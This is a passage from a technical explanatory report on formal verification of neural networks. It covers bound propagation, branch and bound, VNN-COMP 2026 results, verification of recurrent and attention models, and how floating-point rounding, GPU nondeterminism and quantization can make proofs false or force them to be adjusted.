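Most leading tools now combine a quick search for counterexamples with bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on the network's values layer by layer. For example, suppose the two-neuron network from earlier, y = relu(x) + relu(−x), must keep y below 1.5 for x from −1 to 1. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second's, since −x also ranges from −1 to 1. Adding these limits puts y between 0 and 2, so the verifier can only return "unknown".

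The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never active together. Both sets of limits were correct, but adding them ignored that both neurons depend on the same x. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* says such methods "can make stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

Branch and bound fixes the mistake by splitting the input range. For x from −1 to 0, the first neuron gives exactly 0 and the second gives between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 1. For x from 0 to 1, the neurons swap roles and y again lies between 0 and 1. The two halves cover every input, which proves the property. If the proof had failed on one half, the verifier could have split that half again, and continued until it either proved the property on every piece or found an input that breaks it.

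Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. In linear bound propagation, the limits are straight lines in the input instead of fixed numbers. If z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), then

relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

because the line on the right joins the ends of the bent ReLU curve and runs above it in between. With l = −1 and u = 1, the line is (z + 1)/2. The network's output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1. The x cancels, and the bound is exact without any splitting.

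For any slope α between 0 and 1, relu(z) is at least αz, and the best slope depends on the network and the property. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient ascent, much as networks are trained, and includes the constraints from each split in its bounds. It still has to split because small errors from each layer add up in a deep network. Splitting the input ranges works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but images have thousands of pixels, so verifiers of image networks usually split on individual neurons, as Reluplex does.

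### What the tools can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit. The tool solves the task by proving the property or producing an input that breaks it. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets of tasks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 11 teams with 13 tools, and 30 sets of tasks, 24 of them in the main track.

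The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. Nearly a third of these tasks came from one set of very small sentence classifiers, and it solved all of them, so its results on each set are more informative than the overall rate.

| Set of tasks | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | ReLU | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
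| Two-level lattice networks | ReLU | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | ReLU | 4,000 | 30 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 images | ReLU, convolutional | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
| VGG16 images | ReLU, convolutional | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% |
| Power-grid predictions | ReLU, sigmoid, sine and cosine | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 99% |
| Small vision transformers | Attention | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62% |

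Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. When researchers first attempted these tasks, some took days and others never finished. Better algorithms and faster machines both contributed to the speedup over the nine years since, but the competition results don't show how much each contributed.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, the largest network in the table with 138 million parameters, but solved under two thirds of the tasks on transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the VGG16 tasks change only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network close to its normal behaviour. Difficulty depends more on how many inputs can vary, how far they can vary, and how many neurons this leaves undecided. The selection of tasks also matters,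 because the designers of several sets removed the tasks that a basic method could already solve.

Training also affects how easy a network is to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One classified 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 66% of the images were both classified correctly and proven by α,β-CROWN to keep the same answer under any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel. When the permitted change grew to 8/255, those figures fell to 57% and 35% for the same design. Wider versions of the first network were slightly more accurate but harder to verify, and 14% of their tasks were still open after 1,000 seconds each.

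The competition also gives evidence of how reliable the tools are. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it, but if every tool wrongly reports a proof, the error goes unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers by NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one by α,β-CROWN as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

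A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks on the vision transformers, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's proofs are doubtful until another tool confirms them. The designers of the vision transformer set had removed almost every case for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also lost points for ten answers on other sets.

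Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It gave no wrong answers, but the use of AI to write a verifier is a good reason to want certificates that a small program can check. The organisers do not yet ask for certificates when a tool reports a proof, though they name this as a longer-term goal.

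### ReLU networks and smooth curves

The ReLU has been popular with verifiers because it is made of two straight pieces. For any fixed set of active neurons, the whole network is a linear function of its input. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue et al., 2025) describes the network as a finite list of flat-sided regions, each with its own formula y = w·x + b. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ such regions, so an exact answer can always be found in principle.

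They use the regions to check a barrier certificate, a function h of a moving system's state, such as the position and speed of a cart. The function must be at least 0 at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. If the system can also never cross from h ≥ 0 to h < 0, it stays safe forever.

In the two-neuron example, h = 1 − relu(x) − relu(−x), so h ≥ 0 exactly when x lies between −1 and 1. Suppose x changes at the rate −x. Within a region, h changes at w times the rate of x. At x = 1, w is −1 and x changes at −1, so h rises at 1. At x = −1, w is 1 and x changes at 1, so h also rises at 1. The system therefore can't leave the safe range. If x changed at the rate +x instead, both products would be −1, so h would fall at both ends of the range and the certificate would be false.

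Ren and colleagues proved that this test, applied in every region that the boundary h = 0 properly crosses or runs along, is necessary as well as sufficient. It can therefore show that a certificate is wrong, which they believe no earlier method for ReLU certificates could do. Some earlier methods treated the ReLU as if it had a slope at its corner, which Ren and colleagues consider insufficiently rigorous.

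Smooth activation functions have no corners and no straight pieces. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A verifier can enclose a stretch of it between straight lines, but some space always remains between the lines and the curve. Over a stretch of width d, the line joining the two ends differs from the sigmoid by at most about 0.012 × d², which is 0.048 for a width of 2 and 0.012 for a width of 1. Splitting a stretch in half cuts this bound to a quarter, but never to zero. Splitting can therefore prove a property that holds with some margin, but it may never settle one that only just holds.

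The best tools can now manage this problem in practice. The power-grid networks in the competition predict how to run a grid, and their final layers use sines, cosines and sigmoids to calculate how badly each prediction violates physical and operating limits. The function that the tool verifies therefore includes part of the world model. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 power-grid tasks, while PyRAT, which came third overall, solved 40. Bright, which came seventh, supports only ReLU networks.

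### Models with memory

A recurrent network processes its input one step at a time and keeps a memory that it updates at each step. To verify it over ten steps, a tool can write out ten copies in a row and treat them as one deep network. However, errors in the bounds carry over to later steps through the memory.

Suppose the memory holds two numbers, and each step replaces u with 0.7(u − v) and v with 0.7(u + v). This rotates the point (u, v) around the origin and brings it slightly closer to the origin, by about 1% per step. If both numbers start between −0.1 and 0.1, neither ever exceeds 0.15 in absolute value. Interval bounds ignore the link between u and v, so they grow by a factor of 1.4 per step and reach about ±2.9 after ten steps. Linear bounds would avoid this error because the update is linear, but a real recurrent network also applies an activation function at each step, which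 introduces new errors.

Writing out the steps as copies of the network also limits the guarantee to the number of steps copied. Covering an unlimited run requires finding a set of memory states that the update never leaves, which is the idea behind the barrier certificate. Several tools, including α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV, support recurrent networks, but the competition's overview does not include these networks among its network types, so there are no comparable figures for how well the tools handle them.

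### Attention and language models

A feed-forward network multiplies variables only by constants, the weights, while a transformer also multiplies variables by each other. Its central operation, attention, computes how much each position in a text or image draws on every other position. It does so by multiplying numbers derived from one position by numbers derived from another, and both depend on the input. The softmax function then turns the results into shares that add up to 1.

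Products are hard to bound closely. If p and q each range from −1 to 1, the tightest linear bounds on pq at p = q = 0 are −1 and 1, although the product is 0. In general, the largest gap between the product and either bound is a quarter of the width of p's range times the width of q's range. Splitting p's range in half only halves this gap, and attention contains a great many such products.

The transformers in the competition are tiny and simplified to make verification easier. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, use a simpler normalisation step than usual, and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN verified 62% of the selected tasks, in which each pixel could change by up to 1/255. Verifiers can handle larger transformers if few inputs vary. One set of tasks includes image generators, some of them transformers, in networks of up to 68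 million parameters. Only five inputs vary, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 tasks.

Current language models have billions of parameters, and many properties people care about concern open-ended text. Researchers have so far applied verifiers to language mostly by checking small networks attached to a larger one. In the competition's sentence classifiers, a language model turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons sorts the list into one of two classes. One such classifier decides whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers generated variants of each sentence, with misspellings, changed words and paraphrases, and found the smallest box containing the resulting lists. The property requires the network to classify every point in the box correctly.

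α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 of these tasks, proving 418 and refuting 662. Neither kind of answer says quite what one would like. A paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover it, and the point that refutes a property may not correspond to any sentence at all. The language model that produces the lists is also outside the proof.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used mechanistic interpretability to shorten proofs about small transformers whose only task was to pick the largest of K numbers. Mechanistic interpretability means reverse-engineering a network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand. They aimed to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all inputs, whereas most verifiers check only the inputs close to one given input at a time.

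The simplest proof runs the network on every input. If the input is a list of K numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs when K = 4 and over 10¹⁸ when K = 10. If researchers have worked out that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can instead bound how much attention each smaller number could draw away from the largest. If this involves only three numbers at a time, there are 64³, or about 260,000, cases to check, however long the list is. The resulting limit is looser because the proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

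Gross and colleagues devised 102 such proof strategies and tried them on models from 151 random starting points and four values of K. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter limits. They identified small, unstructured errors in trained networks as the obstacle. No explanation covers these errors, so a short proof has to allow for the worst case at each step, and the allowances compound. This is discouraging for large models, which have many more layers where this can happen.

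Work on language models is at an earlier stage. The NeuralSAT team presents *ZonoGPT* (2026) as a step towards bounding methods for large GPT models. Another line of research, which includes *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), examines the text a model generates. PCTL is a logic for statements such as "the probability of reaching a bad state within 20 steps is below 1%", and model checking tests such a statement by exploring the possible sequences of states. If a model has ten plausible next words at each step, 20 steps allow 10²⁰ texts, so any such check has to restrict which continuations it follows. The result holds only for the restricted process, and the probability of the omitted continuations has to be added to the risk.

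Some proofs about language models show only that an output was computed correctly. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, a system that generates such proofs for GPT-2, an early language model. Each proof takes under 25 seconds to produce and is about 101 kilobytes long. It would reassure a user who suspects that a provider has swapped the model for a cheaper one, but it doesn't show that the output is safe, because a harmful answer can be computed correctly.

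### Proofs without a chip, at the speed of one

The rules in these methods depend on the network's architecture, so a new architecture needs new rules. The linear upper bound on the ReLU, the enclosure of the sigmoid and the bounds on a product are facts about functions on real numbers, and they hold whatever machine runs the network. The same rules therefore work for a new chip as long as the theorem is about the theoretical network, but such a theorem doesn't cover the deployed network, where the property may fail.

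The speed of these methods does depend on hardware. GPUs suit both bound propagation, which mostly multiplies matrices, and branch and bound, which produces many similar subproblems. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools in 2026 were again those that combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs. Teams could choose between machines of equal cost. The eight highest-placed tools all ran on a machine with a GPU, and the three that ran on a machine with 64 processor cores and no GPU came 9th, 11th and 12th.

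This isn't a controlled comparison, because NNV, in fifth place, used its GPU only for a method that gives statistical guarantees, and the ninth-placed tool was a deliberately simple baseline that does no splitting. But the scale of the work makes dependence on hardware plausible. When Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 tasks from his hard-to-verify classifiers, 2,994 were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each, a total of about 35 days of computing. A machine ten times slower would have completed only a tenth of the search within the same time limit.

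Engineers can search for a proof on a different machine from the one that runs the network. If they can write down the function that an unusual chip computes, they can verify it on a GPU. A GPU also rounds, so errors in the verifier's own arithmetic become a concern. PyRAT's developers claim that its bounds remain correct despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. They offer the GPU for larger networks but don't make the same claim about it.

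## The same network in floating-point arithmetic

PyRAT's safeguards deal with rounding inside the verifier. The machine that runs the network also rounds, and a proof about the theoretical network doesn't cover the resulting errors, even if the verifier's arithmetic is perfect.

### Rounding and the order of additions

A floating-point number is a whole number of limited length multiplied by a power of two. The 32-bit format, the usual default in machine-learning software, keeps 24 binary digits, and the 64-bit format keeps 53. After every operation, the machine rounds the exact result to a number that fits the format, normally the nearest one.

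In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. The number 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 binary digits, and the last one doesn't fit, so the addition returns 2²⁴. 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer, 1, but the same error occurs with larger numbers, and 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0.

The order matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even with 32 bits. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition isn't associative, meaning that the total can depend on how the terms are grouped. Networks consist largely of long sums, so a machine can compute the same layer in a vast number of ways that give slightly different results.

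This hardly affects the cart's neuron. At its worst corner, where a = 0.5 and b = 1.0, a 32-bit chip gets a score of about 0.1000000015 if it starts with 2a − b, and about 0.1000000238 if it adds 0.1 to 2a first. On the stated ranges, the error stays below 0.0000001 whatever the order of the three terms, and the worst-corner proof holds for any error below 0.1. The proof therefore covers the deployed neuron on any chip that follows the usual rounding rules.

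The errors are small because all the numbers in the calculation are similar in size. Rounding becomes dangerous when a calculation involves numbers much larger than its result, as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ does, or when the result is extremely close to the threshold.

### Run-to-run variation on GPUs

A GPU usually computes a long sum by splitting it into blocks, adding up the blocks in parallel and combining the partial totals. The answer can depend on how the sum is split. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 added from left to right gives 2²⁴, because each 1 is lost to rounding, whereas 2²⁴ + (1 + 1) gives the correct 2²⁴ + 2.

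*TAO* attributed variation between runs to the unpredictable order in which parallel threads finish. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that this isn't the main cause in language models. Some kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs, give varying results, but the ones that compute a language model's output do not. The programmer Willison quotes the post's observation that such a computation usually contains "not a single atomic add", the operation threads use to add to a shared total as they finish.

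A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with how many people are using the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how kernels split their sums into blocks. Someone who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get different answers because other people's requests have changed the batch size. According to the passages Willison quotes, this also happens on servers without GPUs.

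*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a language model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the most probable next word, with no deliberate randomness. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses, and that choice affects the rest of the text. Outputs can also vary in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of their parts. Each part has limited capacity, so other users' text can affect which parts process a given word. This changes the function itself as well as its rounding.

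Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by writing kernels that give the same result whatever the batch size, and LMSYS adopted them in SGLang, its software for running language models on servers. According to Karvonen and colleagues, such kernels produce identical results as long as the model, the software and the device stay the same. Each input then has a single output again, which a proof can describe, although that output is no closer to the exact result. Replacing the GPU may still change the output, and many services run on several types of GPU at once.

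### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the theoretical network, and practically sound if they hold for every output of the deployed network. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, and a sum of a few constants is enough to show this.

They start with interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, with every limit rounded outwards. The interval always contains the exact sum. It also contains the machine's result if the verifier adds the terms in the same order as the machine. If the machine may use any order, the interval can miss a possible result. For 1 + 1 + 2²⁴, a verifier working from left to right never has to round, so its interval is the single number 2²⁴ + 2. A 32-bit machine that starts with 2²⁴ gets 2²⁴, which is outside the interval.

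A verifier could try to find the order of addition that gives the lowest result, but no simple rule finds it. Adding the largest numbers first doesn't always give the lowest total, even though small numbers can be lost when added to a large one. For 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25, it gives 2²⁴ + 6, while adding the smallest first gives 2²⁴ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. They also prove that a method that widens every interval to allow for rounding can miss possible results. Linear bound propagation doesn't help, because for a sum of constants it reduces to interval arithmetic.

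To test whether this matters for real tools, Szász and colleagues altered a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, making five versions that work normally in some environments and fail in others. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, and another did the reverse. The accuracy of the other three depended on the order of operations. The researchers ran these in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, an ordinary processor or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. With the PyTorch library on a GPU, one version scored 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten, using the same weights and images.

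They then gave the altered networks to eight published verifiers in ten configurations, with 100 test images each. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of the images.

| Altered network | Environments in which it failed | Configurations that refused every certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to precision | One of two precisions | 0 of 10 |
| Reacts to order, first version | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
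| Reacts to order, second version | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Reacts to order, third version | None of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four correct results on the second version to luck. The third version is a severe test, since the network itself never failed in any of the eight environments. They defend it because nobody can list all the orders of operations that a complex system might use, so a verifier should be prepared for all of them. The precision failure is more clearly relevant in practice, since both formats are common. One of the configurations that failed ran β-CROWN, a method behind the competition winner α,β-CROWN, on a GPU.

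Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would make its proof about the theoretical network more reliable, but it would not catch all of the altered networks. Three of the five behave normally in exact arithmetic, so a correct proof about the exact function would not reveal that they can fail under some precisions or orders of operations. The experiments assume an attacker who chooses the weights and knows something about the environment, which is a realistic threat for a company that downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to vet it. They do not show how much rounding matters for a network that nobody has tampered with.

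### False proofs about untampered networks

Five years earlier, Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had found false proofs about ordinary networks. They trained image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that was also one of the eight tools in the later study. They took 64 test images that MIPVerify had certified and lowered the brightness until the network was only just robust according to MIPVerify. They then searched for a permitted change that made the running network classify the image differently.

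They tried this on five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, two on ordinary processors and three on GPUs, and found a false proof in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, one of the five, is faster but less accurate, and it accounted for 32 of the 82. Engineers who switch to a faster convolution method can therefore invalidate more proofs without changing the network.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so it gave no false proofs about the dimmed images. Its loose bounds acted as a safety margin. Jia and Rinard warned against relying on such a margin, and when they chose the weights themselves, they made CROWN give a false proof too. They also warned against trying to create a margin by verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming robustness only up to 0.09999.

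### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined, among other questions, whether looseness protects a verifier in practice. The method studied is looser than CROWN but very fast. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L × d.

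For the cart's neuron, L is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. At the middle of the stated ranges, a = 0.55 and b = 0.95, and the score is 0.25. The corners are about 0.071 away, so the score can fall by at most 2.24 × 0.071, or about 0.158, and stays above 0.09 throughout the ranges. The worst-corner proof gave a better limit of 0.1, but this one needs only one score and one multiplication. In a classifier, the method compares the winning class's lead over each other class, called the margin, with L × ε, where ε is the largest permitted change to the input. For a deep network, L comes from multiplying limits for the separate layers, which usually overestimates the network's sensitivity.

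Murray started from a certifier that he and two colleagues had formally verified. It does its own calculations in exact fractions, so any false certificates had to come from rounding in the network. He tested it on three 32-bit image classifiers, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

His first search found false certificates for all three networks, and he stopped after finding 30 for each. The changes to the image had distances between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. When he ran the same networks in 16-bit arithmetic, the distances rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

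A second search used the normal certification radii for these networks, which are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. Both the certified image and the changed one had to be ordinary images with 8-bit pixel values. Murray found no false certificate for any of the three. The search can miss examples, but the result is plausible because rounding errors in these networks are tiny and the certifier approves most images by a comfortable margin.

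Murray then altered the MNIST network to make its rounding errors about a million times larger while leaving the exact function almost unchanged. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of these certificates were false. For each of the 24, Murray found an image within the permitted distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks gave at least 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST, or 2.5% of those issued, and at least 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9%.

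For these untampered networks, certificates based on real numbers were safe in practice at the usual radii. But their safety depended on the size of the rounding errors, which the certifier never examined. The two versions of the MNIST network had identical Lipschitz constants and nearly identical margins, yet only one was safe to certify this way.

### Adding a bound on the rounding error

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, the function 2²⁴ + x rounds down to 2²⁴ at x = 1 and up to 2²⁴ + 2 at the next larger 32-bit number, about 1.00000012. The exact result rises by the same amount as x, but the computed result rises by 2, about 17 million times the change in x. However close two inputs are, rounding can push their outputs apart by a fixed amount, so Murray concludes that the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant. Strictly, one does exist,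 because inputs on a machine cannot be closer than the spacing of the format, but it would be too large to be useful for certification.

Murray therefore keeps the constant of the theoretical network and limits the rounding error separately. In 32-bit arithmetic, one rounded operation changes its result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, apart from a minute extra error for numbers close to zero. For a sum of n products, the total error is at most

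((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

again apart from that minute term. This holds for every order of addition. It avoids the search for the worst order by accepting a limit that is somewhat too large. Szász and colleagues defeated the widened intervals with nine 1s and 2²⁴. The exact total is 2²⁴ + 9 and the worst order loses all nine 1s, an error of 9, while Murray's formula allows for about 10.

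The bound then moves through the network one layer at a time. If the numbers entering a layer are wrong by at most D, the layer can magnify that error by at most its own Lipschitz limit, with a small correction, and it adds fresh rounding errors of its own. The result is a limit E on how far rounding can move the margin. The certificate now requires

margin − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ covers the original image and E₂ covers every permitted change to it. Two terms are necessary because the Lipschitz constant applies only to exact numbers. The argument has to pass from the measured margin to the exact one, move to the changed image, and then return to what the machine would compute there. For the cart's neuron, both errors are below 0.0000001, so the score still stays above 0.09.

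The new certifier rejected all the earlier false certificates. On the three altered networks, it certified no images at the standard radii, so it also rejected the many images for which Murray had found no counterexample.

Untampered networks lose certificates. Murray measured this loss on six networks in 32-bit arithmetic. In a second version, he also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and used the measured differences to tighten the bound.

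| Network | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | Certified with the rounding bound | Certified with the bound and 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 kinds of character | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 kinds of character | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

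The loss on CIFAR-10 is 27 percentage points. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while the room the certificate leaves for them depends on the permitted change. CIFAR-10 images, which consist of 3,072 numbers, are 207 times as large as the permitted change, compared with 35 times for the EMNIST network with 62 kinds of character. That network has the same hidden layers but loses just over one point, so the size of the network doesn't explain the loss on CIFAR-10.

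Applying the bound lost no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic the certifier approved nothing, because u is 2⁻¹¹ and the formula for a sum of 3,072 products allows an error about 3.5 times the sum of the products' absolute values. The method therefore currently fails on the many AI chips that favour formats of 16 bits or fewer for speed, where rounding matters most.

Murray's method is quick, however, checking an image in 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop after seconds to minutes of preparation per network. Murray compared it with ERAN, an older tool that also allows for rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, his method kept at least 98.3% of the accuracy that it could prove in exact arithmetic on four of five image networks, and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. ERAN kept 99.6% on MNIST but between 1.3% and 70% on the others. The two tools certify different sets of changed images, so the comparison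 is approximate. Murray calls ERAN sound for floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues dispute this for machines whose order of operations can vary. Methods from ERAN were among those that failed to detect the networks that Szász and colleagues had altered.

Even Murray's bound holds only if the chip follows IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, and rounds each operation separately to the nearest number the format can represent. The chip must also use gradual underflow, which means that extremely small results lose digits before they become 0. The certifier checks that no number grows too large for the format. The activation function must be computed without rounding, which allows the ReLU but excludes the sigmoid.

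Common software breaks some of these assumptions. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, turns extremely small 32-bit and 64-bit numbers into 0 and offers no supported way to prevent it. He worked out larger error terms for this case on paper, but only his main theory has a machine-checked proof, written in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. For his experiments he avoided TensorFlow and ran the networks one operation at a time on an ordinary processor. Companies typically run large networks with fused operations, specialised kernels and low-precision accelerators, which he leaves to future work.

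The certifier, about 2,000 lines of Python, has not been formally proved correct. Murray wrote it and the Rocq proofs with the help of AI tools. Rocq checks a proof regardless of where it came from, but he relied on audits and comparisons with the earlier verified certifier to check the Python program.

### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, rather than a formula that represents it. Software verifiers already do this for ordinary programs. They work with the actual number formats, so their analysis includes rounding and the order of operations.

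*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error that such a tool can find. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign activation function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. But in 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the larger x gives a sum just above 16, where 32-bit numbers are further apart, and the sum rounds up by enough to make the fraction smaller.

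To test the tools, Manino and colleagues assembled 912 verification problems in the programming language C, from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer to most of them from how they had built the problem or from exhaustive testing. For problems taken from the neural-network verification competition, they checked whether known counterexamples also violated the property in the C program. They dropped two of 208 properties because no known counterexample violated them in C, so changing the arithmetic can remove a violation as well as create one.

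They ran eight leading software verifiers, with 15 minutes of processor time for each problem. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the problems and a wrong one for 3%, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Even the smallest network in Murray's experiments has 216,000 parameters, more than the largest in this collection.

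Part of the difficulty comes from C's mathematical library, which supplies functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. The C standard leaves the exact results of these functions to each implementation, so a verifier has to know which implementation the program will use. Manino and colleagues gave the tools the code of two such libraries, but the results barely improved. The tools have improved unevenly since 2023, when an earlier version of the collection appeared.

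### What each remedy has to know about the machine

The three remedies rely on different facts about the hardware.

| Remedy | Facts about the machine that the proof needs | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the environment | Number format, rounding rule and exact order of every operation | Deterministic kernels exist; Szász and colleagues propose verifiers that follow the same order but did not build one |
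| Bound the deviation | Number format, largest error of a single operation and treatment of extremely small numbers | Works for dense ReLU networks in 32-bit arithmetic, with a large loss on CIFAR-10 |
| Verify the program | Behaviour of every operation in the code, including its libraries and the settings of the processor | Unreliable beyond one layer |

Fixing the environment would allow the tightest proof, because the verifier could follow the machine's own order of operations and would not have to allow for others. The proof would apply to one combination of chip, library and kernels, and an update to any of them could require a new one. That may be acceptable for the cart, whose manufacturer chooses the processor and can freeze the software. It is much less suitable for a cloud service, where a request may reach any of several types of GPU.

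A bound on the deviation is easier to transfer between machines. It doesn't depend on the order of additions, so the same certificate covers any 32-bit chip and library that follow the assumed rounding rules. The bound is looser, though, because it allows for errors that most machines never make. This looks like the best of the three approaches for untampered networks, where the extra looseness usually matters little, although nobody has yet demonstrated it for 16-bit formats or for transformers.

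Verifying the program requires the most detailed knowledge, but it catches mistakes that the other two approaches miss, such as an error in the code that implements a layer. It is the least practical of the three. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which software verifiers could not prove that different ways of multiplying matrices give equivalent results for blocks of numbers larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

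Jia and Rinard suggested avoiding the problem by restricting a network's weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are coarse enough, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes the small floating-point errors. The network then in effect computes with whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order as long as no total grows too large for the format.

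## Networks that run in integer arithmetic

Engineers already run many networks in a form close to the one Jia and Rinard suggested, though they do it to save energy and memory. They convert a trained network's weights and signals to small whole numbers, which integer circuits can process. This conversion, called quantization, is standard on phones and embedded devices. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, give the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, a car computer designed for 8-bit networks.

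To quantize a number, an engineer chooses a step size, divides the number by it and rounds the result to an integer. An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, for instance −128 to 127, and any result outside that range is replaced by the nearest limit. To run a layer, the chip multiplies integer inputs by integer weights and adds up the products in a wider register, usually of 32 bits. It then rescales and rounds the total, replaces a negative result with 0, as a ReLU would, and caps large results at the highest permitted value.

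The cart's neuron, s = 2a − b + 0.1, already has whole-number weights, so only the inputs and the constant need rounding. With steps of 0.25, the constant 0.1 is 0.4 of a step and rounds to 0. Every a from 0.5 to 0.6 rounds to 2 steps, and every b from 0.9 to 1.0 rounds to 4. The score is 2 × 2 − 4 + 0 = 0 for every permitted input, so the property fails and the cart never brakes in the situation the property describes.

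With steps of 0.125, the constant becomes 1 step, a becomes 4 or 5, and b becomes 7 or 8. The four combinations of a and b give scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps. The lowest score is 1 step, or 0.125, so checking these four cases proves that the property holds.

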